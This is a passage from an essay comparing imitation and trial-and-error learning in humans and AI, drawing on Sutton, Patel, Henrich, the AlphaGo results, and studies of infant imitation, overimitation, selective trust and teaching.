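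Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these differences affected the physical tasks too, where the chimpanzees had kept up. The children had also been shyer than the apes, and the one study to compare human and ape demonstrators directly had found no difference. They also cited a survey in which Christophe Boesch, who had signed the letter against them, concluded that the use of human testers did not seem to explain why humans did better. But they wrote that apes, though skilled social learners, often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, while children tend to follow the method they have seen. The apes' score of 10 per cent on social learning may therefore reflect their preferences more than their ability.

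Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, raise a problem that this reply doesn't solve. The children had grown up among people who point at things and look at what they are talking about. That experience would help a child find food an experimenter points to but would hardly help her compare quantities, so upbringing alone could produce a gap in the social tasks and none in the physical ones. Leavens had reanalysed an earlier study that included two apes brought up in human surroundings, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika. These two apes used a pointing gesture to find hidden objects about as well as the children did.

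Two apes are too few to settle the question, and the apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested had grown up in close contact with human carers, though not in human families. Wobber and colleagues (2014) later compared how children and apes develop and again found larger differences in social skills than in physical ones, though upbringing could have contributed to that result too. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* sensibly warns against treating the performance of deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do.

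Herrmann and colleagues also raise the possibility that humans are distinctive in understanding causes they can't see, including other people's thoughts. The children did better than the chimpanzees at some physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as working out from a noise where a reward was. If so, that would give some support to Pinker's side.

The results still pose a problem for Sutton. Toddlers handled the physical world about as well as chimpanzees did, as he might have predicted, but they were much more likely to copy a method someone had shown them. If their upbringing gave them this tendency, then other people had been shaping their way of learning since birth, which makes it harder to treat culture as a late addition.

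### What follows for experience

A group of strangers is unlikely to recreate in a year or two what the inhabitants of a harsh place have worked out over centuries. The explorers' experiences support that conclusion, even with the doubts about Franklin, but they don't show that experience matters little. Amundsen had two winters to practise what his teachers showed him. Henrich told Patel that hunters in foraging societies run fastest in their early twenties but hunt best between 36 and 40, and that at 18 they don't yet bring home enough to feed themselves. At 18 they have been around hunters all their lives, so they probably still lack things they can't get from watching.

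People had to discover each part of the seal hunt before anyone could teach it. Humans had reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and the first to arrive had no locals to learn from. Boyd and colleagues think such skills grow through small improvements, some of them lucky accidents, over many generations. Even after an accident, someone has to notice that the new way works. On their theory, then, people must learn from experience, though no one person has to learn very much that way.

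Patel is therefore right that no person could reason out a seal hunt from scratch. The argument applies better to a robot on real ice than to a program that proves theorems, because the robot would also get few attempts and might not survive a mistake.

Henrich was cautious about applying his theory to AI. Patel suggested to him that AI systems might far outdo human culture, because they could copy everything they know, communicate without words and exist in any number. Henrich agreed that AI had great potential to expand the "collective brain", his term for a population whose members learn from one another. But he wondered what would happen when training data ran out, and what would replace the chance meetings and mistakes that lead to innovations. He cited research showing that Silicon Valley companies refer to each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops.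 He also said that a huge number of innovations came from someone copying a thing incorrectly and getting something better.

When Patel asked about billions of AIs in constant contact, Henrich said, "I don't have strong opinions about any of this". He noted that shocks such as wars, pandemics and bad weather keep bringing new information into human societies, and said he would worry about a system too uniform to get them. He also thought that copying a successful culture too exactly could preserve it after circumstances had changed, although keeping many different versions might solve this.

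Henrich's main worry about AI was where new information would come from. Silver and Sutton share that worry and propose experience as the source, an answer Henrich neither endorsed nor ruled out.

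## The view that imitation and experience work together

About a week after the interview came out, Patel published an essay accepting much of Sutton's criticism. He agreed that language models don't keep learning after their training ends, that they need far too many examples, and that they depend on human data that will run out. But he thought Sutton was wrong to treat imitation and reinforcement learning as opposites, because a machine can start with one and go on to the other.

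### Why a learner needs a first success

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a learner already does occasionally. Suppose a model attempts a hard maths problem and a program marks only the final answer. If the model gets it right once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will give it about ten successes to learn from. If it strings words together at random, it will almost certainly score zero on every attempt, and the scores then won't distinguish its better attempts from its worse ones.

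Patel thinks human text solves this problem by teaching the model to write things that look like solutions, a few of which are right. He says nobody could have trained from scratch the models that won Olympiad gold or those that write whole applications. He cites no experiment, but the arithmetic makes his claim plausible.

He agrees with Sutton that a model of what people say is not a model of the world, but he cares more about whether a model of what people say helps a machine learn about the world. He borrows a comparison between pretraining data and fossil fuels from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Fossil fuels will run out, but people could not have got from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels without them.

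Patel also claims that predicting text already is reinforcement learning, with an episode one token long. The model guesses the next token and earns more the better its guess. He is partly right. Suppose the reward is 1 when the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. With only one step, the sum in the formula for J(π) has a single term, and the expected reward is just p, the probability the model gives to the correct token. Pretraining also raises p, but it does so by climbing the slope of log p, and the two slopes differ:

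∇p = p ∇log p

Both learners therefore move in the same direction, but the reinforcement learner's average step is only p times as large, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. If p is one in 10,000, the step is 10,000 times smaller. A learner told only that its guess is wrong has to keep guessing, while one shown the right word can learn from it immediately. This is a good reason to begin with imitation, but it also means imitation isn't just a short version of reinforcement learning.

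A one-token episode also leaves out what Sutton cares about most, the ability of the learner's guess to change what happens next. Patel notes a different drawback of long episodes, where a model may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn only about one bit from the single verdict at the end. He thinks animals learn much more because they also learn from everything they observe along the way, which is close to what Sutton had told him.

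Patel is least sure about the order in which AI developers work, and writes, "Maybe this won't work!" They build an imitator first and then add goals, whereas evolution produced goals first and imitation later. The girl copying her aunt already wants the nut, so she has a reason to attend to the hammering and ignore the humming. A model in pretraining has to predict both.

### What happened in Go

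DeepMind has built programs that play the board game Go both with and without learning from human games, and comparing them is close to an experiment. The original AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and started by playing random moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

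That score makes human data look worse than it was, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the new design to imitate human moves. It played better than AlphaGo Zero at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. This is evidence against relying on imitation alone, which Patel did not propose.

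The program AlphaGo Master comes closer to his proposal. It combined AlphaGo Zero's algorithm with human games and hand-picked features of the board. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master 89–11. Human knowledge may have held Master back, but the match can't separate the effect of the games from that of the features.

Patel concludes that human data isn't necessarily harmful but stops helping much at a large enough scale. The results fit that reading, but they also fit Sutton's, since the program trained without human data won.

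Go is also unusually easy to start learning from scratch. When a program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so even random play produces a success each time. AlphaGo Zero therefore never lacked successes to learn from, which is the problem Patel's prior is supposed to solve. A beginner hunting seals on the ice, by contrast, can fail every day until she starves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extends the method to two more games with AlphaZero, but those games offer the same advantage.

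AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. It found corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations that were previously unknown. It was slow to learn "ladders", a pattern of captures that human players learn early. A single learner can therefore recover much of a human tradition in days if it can play millions of games in that time. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many.

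### Sutton's objection from history

Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly in practice, perhaps because researchers grow attached to it. *The Bitter Lesson* adds that building in human knowledge takes time away from methods that use more computation, and tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up. These are claims about researchers and their programs, so studies of children can't settle them. "Always" is also too strong, since the original AlphaGo used human games and still beat one of the best players in the world.

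Sutton sounded more conciliatory in 2026 in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a Sequoia Capital interview about Oak Lab, the company he founded with his former student Javed. He said AlphaZero's success had made him feel vindicated but "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help. He also called learning from other people "extremely important", but still denied that it was supervised learning, again because nobody can tell a learner which muscles to move.

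Javed had no objection to pretraining itself, but he objected that the models stop learning afterwards. He also gave a technical reason for not simply switching learning back on: updating a current network on one new example at a time makes it lose much of what it had learned. He and Sutton want every connection to have its own learning speed, which the network must also learn, so Javed thinks they would have to train a new model from scratch. This is a better argument than the one about researchers' habits, but it counts against how developers trained today's models, and a new model could still learn from human text.

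### A controller that decides how to learn

Dupoux and colleagues propose replacing the fixed sequence of training stages with a system that determines when to learn from observation, which they call System A, and when to learn from action, which they call System B.

Learning from observation works well with a lot of data and can find abstract patterns useful in many tasks. But an observer has no way to decide what to look at next, its knowledge isn't connected to anything it can do, and it struggles to tell causes from coincidences. Learning from action ties knowledge to results and can find solutions nobody has thought of, but it needs a huge number of attempts, a clear reward and a manageable set of possible actions. That set is small in chess, while a robot may have 200 to 300 ways to move its joints.

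Learning by watching and learning by acting can each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. A learner that has watched the world can predict what an action will do before trying it, and can treat surprise as a reward for exploring. A learner that acts can turn its head towards something informative, or push an object to find out whether it causes a noise.

Imitation requires both watching and practice. When a girl watches her aunt strike a nut, she sees her aunt's arm from the outside, but to copy the movement she has to control her own, shorter arm. Dupoux and colleagues call this the retargeting problem. The girl can try to reproduce the result, or she can learn how other people's movements correspond to hers, which takes practice as well as watching. Robot engineers often avoid the problem by having a person operate the robot directly, which limits how many skills they can teach it.

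The controller, System M, would use signals such as uncertainty and prediction error to switch between watching, practising and replaying memories. Dupoux and colleagues think evolution fixed the controller in animals, and they propose to find one for machines by simulating evolution. This would take millions of simulated lifetimes, because each would count as a single data point. They haven't built the system, so their argument about what machines lack can't yet show that supplying it would work. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

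### Advice and copying in simulated worlds

Two groups have built working learners on a much smaller scale. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, studied how people and a computer model learn unfamiliar video games. The screen shows only coloured squares, and players have to find out what kills them and how to win. The model compares theories about the rules, written T, using its experience of the game, E, and any advice it has read, L:

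P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

P(T) is the prior, which favours theories with few rules. The model estimates P(E | T) by running the theory as a simulated game and checking whether similar things happen. It estimates P(L | T) by using a language model to judge how likely someone who believed the theory would be to give that advice. Suppose the learner thinks yellow squares are as likely to be deadly as harmless, and then reads a warning to avoid them. If someone who believed them deadly would be ten times as likely to write the warning as someone who believed them harmless, the learner's odds that they are deadly rise to ten to one without any direct experience of the squares.

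Colas and colleagues split 120 people into three equal groups, which played with no advice, advice from an earlier human player, or advice from the model. Each person played five of the ten games. Human advice cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25, and the number the model needed from 2.5 to 1.25. Human advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, as Sutton might have expected.

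About one human message in nine contained a mistake. In one game, a person and a model who had read that the green squares were dangerous avoided them for the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average and came to no harm. A critical social learner copies first and then checks the result, so she could recover from bad advice. But if the advice is to avoid something, following it gives her no result to check.

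The group also ran chains of ten simulated learners, in which each learner had two lives in a game before writing advice for the next. Later learners outperformed the first in all eight games that the first hadn't already mastered, though performance sometimes dropped again in two of them. One of those two games had two good strategies, and advice that described only one could steer later learners away from the other.

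A program that learned purely by trial and error failed to pass a single level in ten lives, and a language model on its own never passed more than one level of any game. The full model could solve all ten games without advice, so these failures don't prove the value of combining the two. Much of the full model's advantage came from expressing its theories in the same programming language as the games, the kind of built-in human knowledge that Sutton warns against. The language model was Llama 3.1, from 2024, so its failure is weak evidence about newer ones.

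*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a learner can acquire an expert's knowledge without working out what the expert wants or believes. Simulated learners searched a walled grid of 100 squares for rewards, first alongside an expert for ten rounds and then alone for ten more. Some learners tended to follow the expert, while others raised their estimate of a move's value whenever they saw the expert make it. One version of each type built a map and planned with it, and the other learned only which moves led to rewards.

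With the expert present, all the copiers did better than the best solitary learner. Once the expert left, the followers without a map did worse than mapless learners that had never had an expert, probably because they knew little beyond the expert's routes. Followers with a map kept improving and overtook the other copiers. Their maps had also become more like the expert's than a solitary learner's map was. Following still helped them after the expert left because, unlike the mapless followers, they could use what they had seen on the way to plan for themselves.

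Keßler and colleagues used an optimising program to choose the copiers' learning rates based on their scores with the expert present. The program kept choosing rates so low that the copiers learned little for themselves and did badly alone, so the researchers had to use the solitary learners' rates instead.

These are only simulations, with a reliable expert and fixed walls, but they support Patel's claim that copying can help a learner understand its surroundings. However, the copiers also acted for themselves from the first round, whereas a language model copies throughout pretraining before it starts to act.

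### Where the positions part

Patel, Sutton and Henrich all leave room for both kinds of learning, but they disagree, or have yet to agree, on four questions.

1. Do children become competent mainly by trying things, or does copying guide them from early on? The answer depends on how much children copy, how much adults teach them, and how much they work out through play and practice.
2. Could individuals rebuild what they inherit? AlphaGo Zero did so for much of Go, but Henrich doubts that a person could do it for a way of life. Children who grow up without other people's knowledge, and small groups cut off from their neighbours, come closest to a test.
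3. Does new knowledge come mainly from an agent's own experiments, or from large populations whose members copy one another and make lucky mistakes? It matters here whether people have to understand a tool in order to improve it.
4. Does training on text resemble human cultural learning, even as loosely as Patel thinks? If children learn from others only because they can also act, ask questions and choose whom to trust, their success is weaker evidence for a model that begins with text alone.

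## Whether children copy blindly or judge what and whom to copy

If newborn babies could imitate, copying would be as basic to people as trial and error, and Sutton would be wrong to leave it out of his account of how learning starts. In 1977 the psychologists Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Psychologists had thought this ability took months to develop. A baby can see her father's tongue but not her own, so to copy him she would need an inborn way of matching a movement she sees to one she feels.

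### Tongues in the first weeks of life

A baby who sticks out her tongue after an adult does may have been about to do it anyway. Researchers therefore compare how often she does it when the adult sticks out his tongue with how often she does it when he does something else. The result can depend heavily on which other action they use for the comparison.

Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, tested 106 babies at one, three, six and nine weeks of age, using many more comparisons than earlier researchers. An adult made nine gestures (faces, hand movements and sounds), and the babies also saw a spoon poke through a tube and a box open. If babies imitate, they should make each gesture more often when the adult makes it than during any of the other ten displays. The babies did not do this for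 any of the nine gestures at any age. They stuck out their tongues more often when the adult did than during seven of the other displays, but about as often when they saw an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face.

These results suggest why earlier researchers might have seen imitation. They usually compared how babies responded to someone sticking out their tongue with how they responded to an open mouth. When Oostenbroek and colleagues made only that comparison, the babies in their study seemed to imitate at one week and at nine weeks. The effect disappeared at every age when they used a happy face as the comparison instead.

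However, requiring a gesture to beat all ten alternatives is a strict test. If ten independent comparisons each had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, all ten would detect it only about 11 per cent of the time. These comparisons weren't independent, because each used the same count of responses to the tongue, so the risk of missing a real effect was lower than the 89 per cent this implies. The three displays that did as well as the tongue were also all moving faces, which seems unlikely to be chance.

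In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the study's raw data and reported that the babies had imitated tongue protrusion at all four ages. They also listed 11 design flaws that they believed biased the study against finding imitation. *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls the new analysis "statistically liberal" and objects that Meltzoff's group chose it after the data were in. Another defence, *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, points out that most of the studies that failed to find imitation tested babies more than a week old, while the great majority of studies in the first week found it. Oostenbroek's youngest babies were eleven days old on average.

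Davis, Redshaw and colleagues pooled 336 results from 33 groups of newborns in *Does neonatal imitation exist?* On average, babies made the matching gesture more often, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the results varied widely, and none of 13 differences in method explained why. Only the lead researcher's institution helped predict a study's result. The team suggests that some laboratories may have a technique nobody has identified, or that researchers have had too much freedom in choosing what to measure and report. Several members of the team had also worked on the 2016 study, so they too had a stake in the dispute.

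Even if newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, they may not be imitating. *Enactivism and neonatal imitation* reviews two simpler explanations. The adult's tongue may look like an approaching nipple and trigger a sucking reflex, or the baby may be excited and exploring with her mouth, since newborns also stick out their tongues in response to bright lights and music. The evidence for inborn imitation is therefore too weak for Patel to rely on, and a response limited to tongues would not help anyone learn a skill such as nut cracking.

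### How a baby might learn to imitate

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that children learn to imitate much as they learn to read. In her *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she calls imitation a "cognitive gadget", a mental tool that each child builds with general learning abilities and information from other people. Genes supply the general abilities, but people pass on the gadget itself through social interaction.

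The process she proposes is simple association. When a baby opens her mouth and her father copies her, she feels her own movement and sees his at nearly the same moment. After many repetitions, seeing an open mouth is enough to activate the movement that produces one. The baby can then match other people's mouths to her own without any inborn knowledge of how they correspond.

Heyes's theory partly supports both sides. Sutton can argue that imitation grows out of a more basic kind of learning that humans share with other animals, and that a baby has to move before she can copy. Patel can argue that she needs other people to become a good imitator, because she learns to copy facial expressions from adults who copy hers. On this view, culture helps build imitation, one of a child's main tools for learning, rather than just adding to a finished learner.

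The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Earlier research, cited in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation* (Richmond, Parrett and colleagues, 2026), found that four-month-olds whose mothers imitated their expressions more often also mimicked other people's faces more. But this may be because sociable mothers have sociable babies. Richmond and colleagues therefore gave some four-month-olds a toy with a mirror and others the same toy with the mirror covered, and asked parents to let them play with it for about 20 minutes a day for two weeks. A mirror shows a baby her own movements as she makes them, so it should teach the same associations as a parent who copies her.

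Before and after the two weeks, the babies watched videos of other babies' faces while sensors recorded their brain activity and the tiny movements of their facial muscles. The mirror increased activity over the part of the brain that controls movement, as the theory predicts, but it did not increase mimicry, though two weeks may have been too short to do so. The brain result is shaky because 34 of the 52 babies in that analysis had no usable recording from before the training, and the researchers substituted the average for each baby's group. Richmond and colleagues say that a consortium called ManyBabies plans to repeat the original newborn experiments in many laboratories with one standard procedure.

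### Switching on a lamp with your head

Babies copy others by the age of one, and a famous 2002 experiment seemed to show that they also think about why the other person acted as she did. György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király had 14-month-olds watch a woman switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. Some babies saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while others saw her do it when her hands were busy holding a blanket around her shoulders. When the babies got the lamp themselves, about two-thirds of the first group used their heads, but only about a fifth of the second group did.

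Gergely and his colleagues called this *rational imitation*. A woman with free hands could have used them, so she must have had a reason to use her head, whereas a woman holding a blanket had no choice. If 14-month-olds reason like this, they already copy selectively, taking into account what else the person could have done.

Other psychologists have suggested explanations that require much less reasoning from the babies. Markus Paulus and his colleagues argued in 2011 that a baby can't lean forward and touch a lamp with her head unless she props herself up on her hands, so she could match the movement of the woman with her hands on the table but not that of the woman in the blanket. Miriam Beisert and her colleagues proposed in 2012 that the blanket distracted the babies from what the woman did with her head. When they changed how eye-catching the surroundings were, they got the opposite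 of the pattern that rational imitation predicts.

Attention may also explain the results of later versions of the experiment, which Heyes (2017), in *When does social learning become cultural learning?*, reviews. In one, 14-month-olds watched a video of a baby, a small child or an adult touching a light box with their forehead. Only those who had seen the adult copied the action more than babies who had seen nobody do it. But when the same researchers showed familiar actions, such as putting a stick into a hole, babies copied only another baby. The researchers had predicted this because they thought infants would turn to adults to learn something new and to other babies to be sociable.

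Heyes suggests instead that babies looked more at the adult's face in both experiments. Watching the face would help them notice a head movement but distract them from a stick and a hole. In another study, German babies copied the head touch more often from a man who had told them a story in German than from one who had told it in Russian. Heyes offers a similar explanation, since the babies also looked at the screen longer when the man spoke German.

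Several research groups have found that babies copy the head touch only in some situations, but this doesn't establish that they reason about the other person's options. For the argument about AI, it may matter more that the babies copied selectively, whatever the reason. Attention can produce a good deal of selectivity without any judgement.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children know much more about how things work, but they can still copy steps that serve no purpose. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species copied everything. When it was transparent and they could see that the stick did nothing, the chimpanzees skipped that step but the children still copied it.

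The chimpanzees seem more sensible here, and they also copied faithfully when they couldn't see how the box worked. That faithful copying supports the suspicion that apes score low on social learning in other experiments partly because of their preferences.

In 2007, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tested the limits of children's overimitation. They first praised children for pointing out unnecessary steps in someone else's actions, and in one version they told the children to leave out anything silly. The children still copied useless steps, but much less often when a step involved a part that wasn't connected to the rest of the object. Lyons and his colleagues concluded that when children see an adult do something to an object on purpose, they tend to treat the action as part of how the object works.

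Such a tendency can be useful. Copying a puzzling step pays if

pL > c

where p is the chance that the step matters, L is what the learner loses by omitting it if it does, and c is the cost of doing it. Suppose that tapping a stone on her knee takes the girl one second, and that spoiling a nut wastes ten minutes of work. The tap is then worth copying if there is more than one chance in 600 that it matters. Burke and Wills left out steps in preparing nardoo and probably died of it, so a habit of copying everything might have saved them.

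This explanation is less convincing when the box is transparent, because the child can see that the stick does nothing. Gelpi and Buchsbaum (2022), in *Children as cultural explorers*, describe further evidence that ignorance of causes can't fully explain overimitation. Adults overimitate even more than children do, although they know more about causes, and most children realise that the extra step isn't necessary. Preschoolers who have seen someone perform a useless action also protest when the next person leaves it out. People don't usually object when someone finds a quicker way to open a box, so these children seem to treat the action as a rule about how the task ought to be done.

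Children may also copy to get on with people. In an experiment that Heyes reviews, five-year-olds watched cartoons of coloured shapes. Some saw a shape that seemed to try to join two others and get left out. These children then copied an adult's tool use in more detail than children who saw similar cartoons without the exclusion. Feeling left out may have made them want to please the adult, but Heyes points out that mild anxiety could instead have made them pay closer attention.

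The causal, normative and social explanations can each be right on different occasions. When a child can't tell whether the aunt's tap on the knee is a technique, a custom or a way of belonging to the family, copying it makes sense in all three cases. A learner that cared only about getting the kernels out would drop the tap once it found that tapping didn't help, but might then miss what the tap means to the people who do it.

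### Whom to believe

Children can copy the steps of a task indiscriminately and still be selective about whom they learn from. In 2005 Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris introduced preschoolers to two speakers. One named familiar objects correctly and the other named them incorrectly. Each then gave a different name to an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred the name from the speaker who had been right. Three-year-olds didn't do this reliably, but they did prefer a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted she didn't.

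A few examples really are enough for a sensible preference. Suppose a listener starts with no idea how accurate either speaker is, then hears one get three names right and the other get three wrong. On the simplest assumptions she should now expect the first to be right four times in five and the second once in five. If they disagree about a fourth name, and exactly one of them is right, the odds favour the first speaker by 16 to 1:

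(4/5 × 4/5) : (1/5 × 1/5) = 16 : 1

Gelpi and Buchsbaum describe a study in which children trusted an expert on dogs more than a neutral speaker about the names of dogs, but not about another subject. The children were less discriminating with a speaker who was wrong about dogs, and preferred the neutral speaker on both subjects.

In another study, four-year-olds heard an adult recommend one of two blocks for switching on a machine, and then saw evidence that the other block worked better. They almost never chose the adult's block if she had said she was guessing, but still chose it about half the time if she had claimed to know. That trust was reasonable if confident adults are usually right about machines, as they probably are in most four-year-olds' experience.

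But children also trust people for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. They favour their mothers, their teachers and familiar cartoon characters. They also prefer people who speak their language or share their gender, and even members of a group to which an experimenter has just randomly assigned them. These preferences may be reasonable when a child knows nothing else about the speaker, since people around her are likely to know the local words and customs. But they can also lead her to accept a mistake because someone familiar made it.

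### The same information from two sources

Many theorists believe that humans have evolved a special readiness to learn from other people. If so, young children might make better use of information when an adult shows it to them than when they discover it themselves. Atkinson, Renner and colleagues (2020), in *Robust, source-independent biases in children’s use of socially and individually acquired information*, tested this with a game played by 172 children in Glasgow and 159 in Beijing, aged 18 months to five years.

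Each round began with two shapes on a screen, one of which hid a cartoon monkey. Either the child or the experimenter picked a shape, and everyone saw whether the monkey was there. Then the child tried to find the monkey, which had not moved. The child could therefore tell from the first pick where to look, whoever had made it. This is hard to arrange with a puzzle box, because children already have expectations about boxes and about adults who show them how to open one.

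| First pick | Who made it | Children who then found the monkey, Glasgow | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey there | Child | 55% | 55% |
| Monkey there | Adult | 56% | 57% |
| Monkey not there | Child | 90% | 89% |
| Monkey not there | Adult | 89% | 88% |

The source made almost no difference. Children rarely repeated a pick that had failed, even when an adult had made it, so they were not copying blindly. They did surprisingly badly after a pick that had succeeded, although they only had to choose the same shape again. Atkinson and colleagues attribute this partly to a desire to explore, since a child who already knows where the monkey is may want to see what is behind the other shape. Small differences by age followed no consistent pattern across the two cities.

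These results fit Heyes's view that children use the same general abilities to learn from people and from the world. They don't show that other people matter little to children, because the experimenters deliberately made the adult's information worth no more than the child's own. Outside the laboratory, the aunt knows things about nuts that the girl can't discover in an afternoon. The game also made failure obvious, whereas a child who copies a useless step and still gets the reward sees nothing go wrong. The same child can therefore consistently reject an adult's failed choice in one task and overimitate in another.

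A child therefore judges what she copies only part of the time. She will drop something that plainly fails, but she seldom checks each step of something that works. Testing every step would take time and spoil nuts, and some customs can't visibly fail.

### What a child needs to know before she can choose

In another experiment that Heyes describes, three-year-olds tried to open a drawer to get a toy. For some it slid open easily, and for others the experimenters had jammed it with putty. All the children then watched an adult press a small button before opening a second drawer. Struggling with the first drawer made children more likely to copy the adult and press the button when they got a third drawer, which opened easily.

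The children may have followed a rule such as "copy others when your own way fails", but Heyes thinks ordinary associative learning would produce the same behaviour. A jammed drawer is unexpected, and animals pay more attention and learn more after an outcome differs from what they expected. This mismatch is close to the prediction error in Sutton's theory. In two further experiments, the children also copied an action more often when it had worked for the adult. Quail do the same, and pigeons stop copying an action that leads to food they no longer want.

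Most of the other preferences have parallels in animals too. Rats and guppies prefer to copy older companions, and gerbils copy familiar ones. Heyes concludes that choosiness alone doesn't show that children have a special mechanism for learning culture. She doesn't claim to rule one out, and her review excludes experiments on whom children believe.

Those experiments also depend on prior knowledge. The children in Koenig and Harris's study could tell which speaker was unreliable only because they already knew the familiar objects' names. This partly supports Sutton, since a learner needs some independent knowledge of the facts before she can judge her teachers. But the children couldn't have worked out those names by experimenting with the objects. They had learned the names from other people, probably from parents whose accuracy they had never tested.

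A child has to start by trusting someone without proof. Age and familiarity are useful guides because the older people she lives with have mostly learned which foods are safe and what things are called. If they are wrong about something, she will learn the mistake from them, and she may need years of experience, or a better-informed stranger, to notice it.

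## How much of what children know is taught

Adults teach children as well as letting them watch. An aunt might call a girl's name, catch her eye, hold up a bitter nut and grimace. If babies are born ready to learn from signals like these, teaching has probably been part of human life for a very long time, and Sutton would be wrong to treat it as a recent and unusual practice found only in schools.

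### Signals that mark a lesson

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, propose that human communication evolved to pass on general knowledge, especially knowledge whose purpose a learner can't see for herself. A baby notices that someone is addressing her when they make eye contact, use her name or speak in the sing-song tone adults use with babies. She then expects the person to draw her attention to something, and she assumes that what she learns about it applies generally. Michelle Kline (2015), in *How to learn about teaching*, illustrates this assumption with the difference between "tigers are always dangerous" and "there is a tiger behind you".

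This assumption would save the girl a lot of time. Tasting one bitter nut teaches her only that this nut is bitter, and she might need to taste several more before she gave up on the whole kind. If she takes her aunt's grimace as a lesson about nuts of that kind, one grimace is enough. *György Gergely on genericity* argues that the bias evolved because it lets infants learn shared general knowledge as well as facts about the moment.

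In 2013 Ildikó Király, Csibra and Gergely tested the theory with the lamp that a woman switches on with her head. Some children saw an adult do this after signalling that the demonstration was for them. Others saw the same action from an adult who did not communicate with them. Children in the first group were more likely to use their own heads, while those in the second tended to switch on the lamp another way. So the signals shifted children from emulation towards imitation, as the theory predicts for an action with no obvious purpose.

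But the signals may just have made the children pay attention. A child whom an adult has just addressed is probably looking at the adult's face, and so is more likely to notice the head movement. Heyes and Beisert's team explained other results with the lamp this way. The 2013 result fits both accounts, because a child who missed the head movement would also have emulated.

Some later findings are harder to explain by attention alone. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) cites experiments in which children kept using an inefficient method an adult had taught them, even though they had seen a better one from someone who wasn't addressing them. But the children may have watched the second person less closely. A more convincing test would keep the adult's signals the same and change only what the child could infer from them.

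### What a teacher leaves out

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) came close to doing this with 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. They built a toy from coloured pipes that could do four things. Pulling one tube out of another made a squeak, a hidden button turned on a light, a pad played notes, and mirrors inside a pair of tubes showed the child her face in reverse.

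An experimenter told some of the children, "I'm going to show you how my toy works", and made it squeak. She did the same with a second group, but then broke off, saying she had to go and write something down. She pretended to a third group that she had just found the toy, and made it squeak as if by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration. She then told all the children to see if they could figure out how the toy worked, and left them to play.

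The children in the first group found an average of 0.72 of the three functions she hadn't shown them, compared with 1.15 to 1.3 in the other groups. They also tried fewer kinds of action (4, compared with 5.3 to 6.15) and stopped playing sooner. They tried fewer things even in the first minute, so their shorter playing time doesn't fully explain the difference.

The taught children missed more of what the toy could do, but their reasoning may have been sound. A helpful teacher who knows a toy well would normally show everything interesting about it, so if she shows only a squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. Suppose a child thinks it equally likely that the toy has a hidden function and that it doesn't. She also thinks that a teacher who knew about one would leave it out only one time in ten. The odds that there is a hidden function are then:

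1/1 × (1/10 ÷ 1) = 1/10

The child's estimate of the chance that the toy has a light falls from one in two to one in eleven. A person is equally likely to find the squeak by accident whether or not the toy also has a light, so the child learns nothing about the light from seeing this happen. She also learns nothing about it from an interrupted lesson if the teacher might have been about to show more.

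The interruption makes attention a less likely explanation, because the experimenter had addressed both groups the same way until then. In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues found that children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing an adult teach another adult. This fits with children reasoning about the lesson, since a teacher might skip what an adult already knows but would tell a child. The result also suggests that a lesson can affect children the teacher isn't addressing.

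But these children were at least four, so the results don't show that babies make the same inference. Gelpi and Buchsbaum note that teaching may not narrow what children learn until later in childhood. The inference works only when the teacher knows the subject and wants to help, so children have another reason to be selective about whom they trust.

Zsoldos and Király tested whether the drawback came from the instruction or from the demonstration. They gave 148 Hungarian preschoolers a toy that squeaked, lit up, lifted a ladybird up a tube and showed a turtle through a periscope. The experimenter either demonstrated a function or waited until the child had found one. In both cases, she then told some of the children, "This is how this toy can be played with!"

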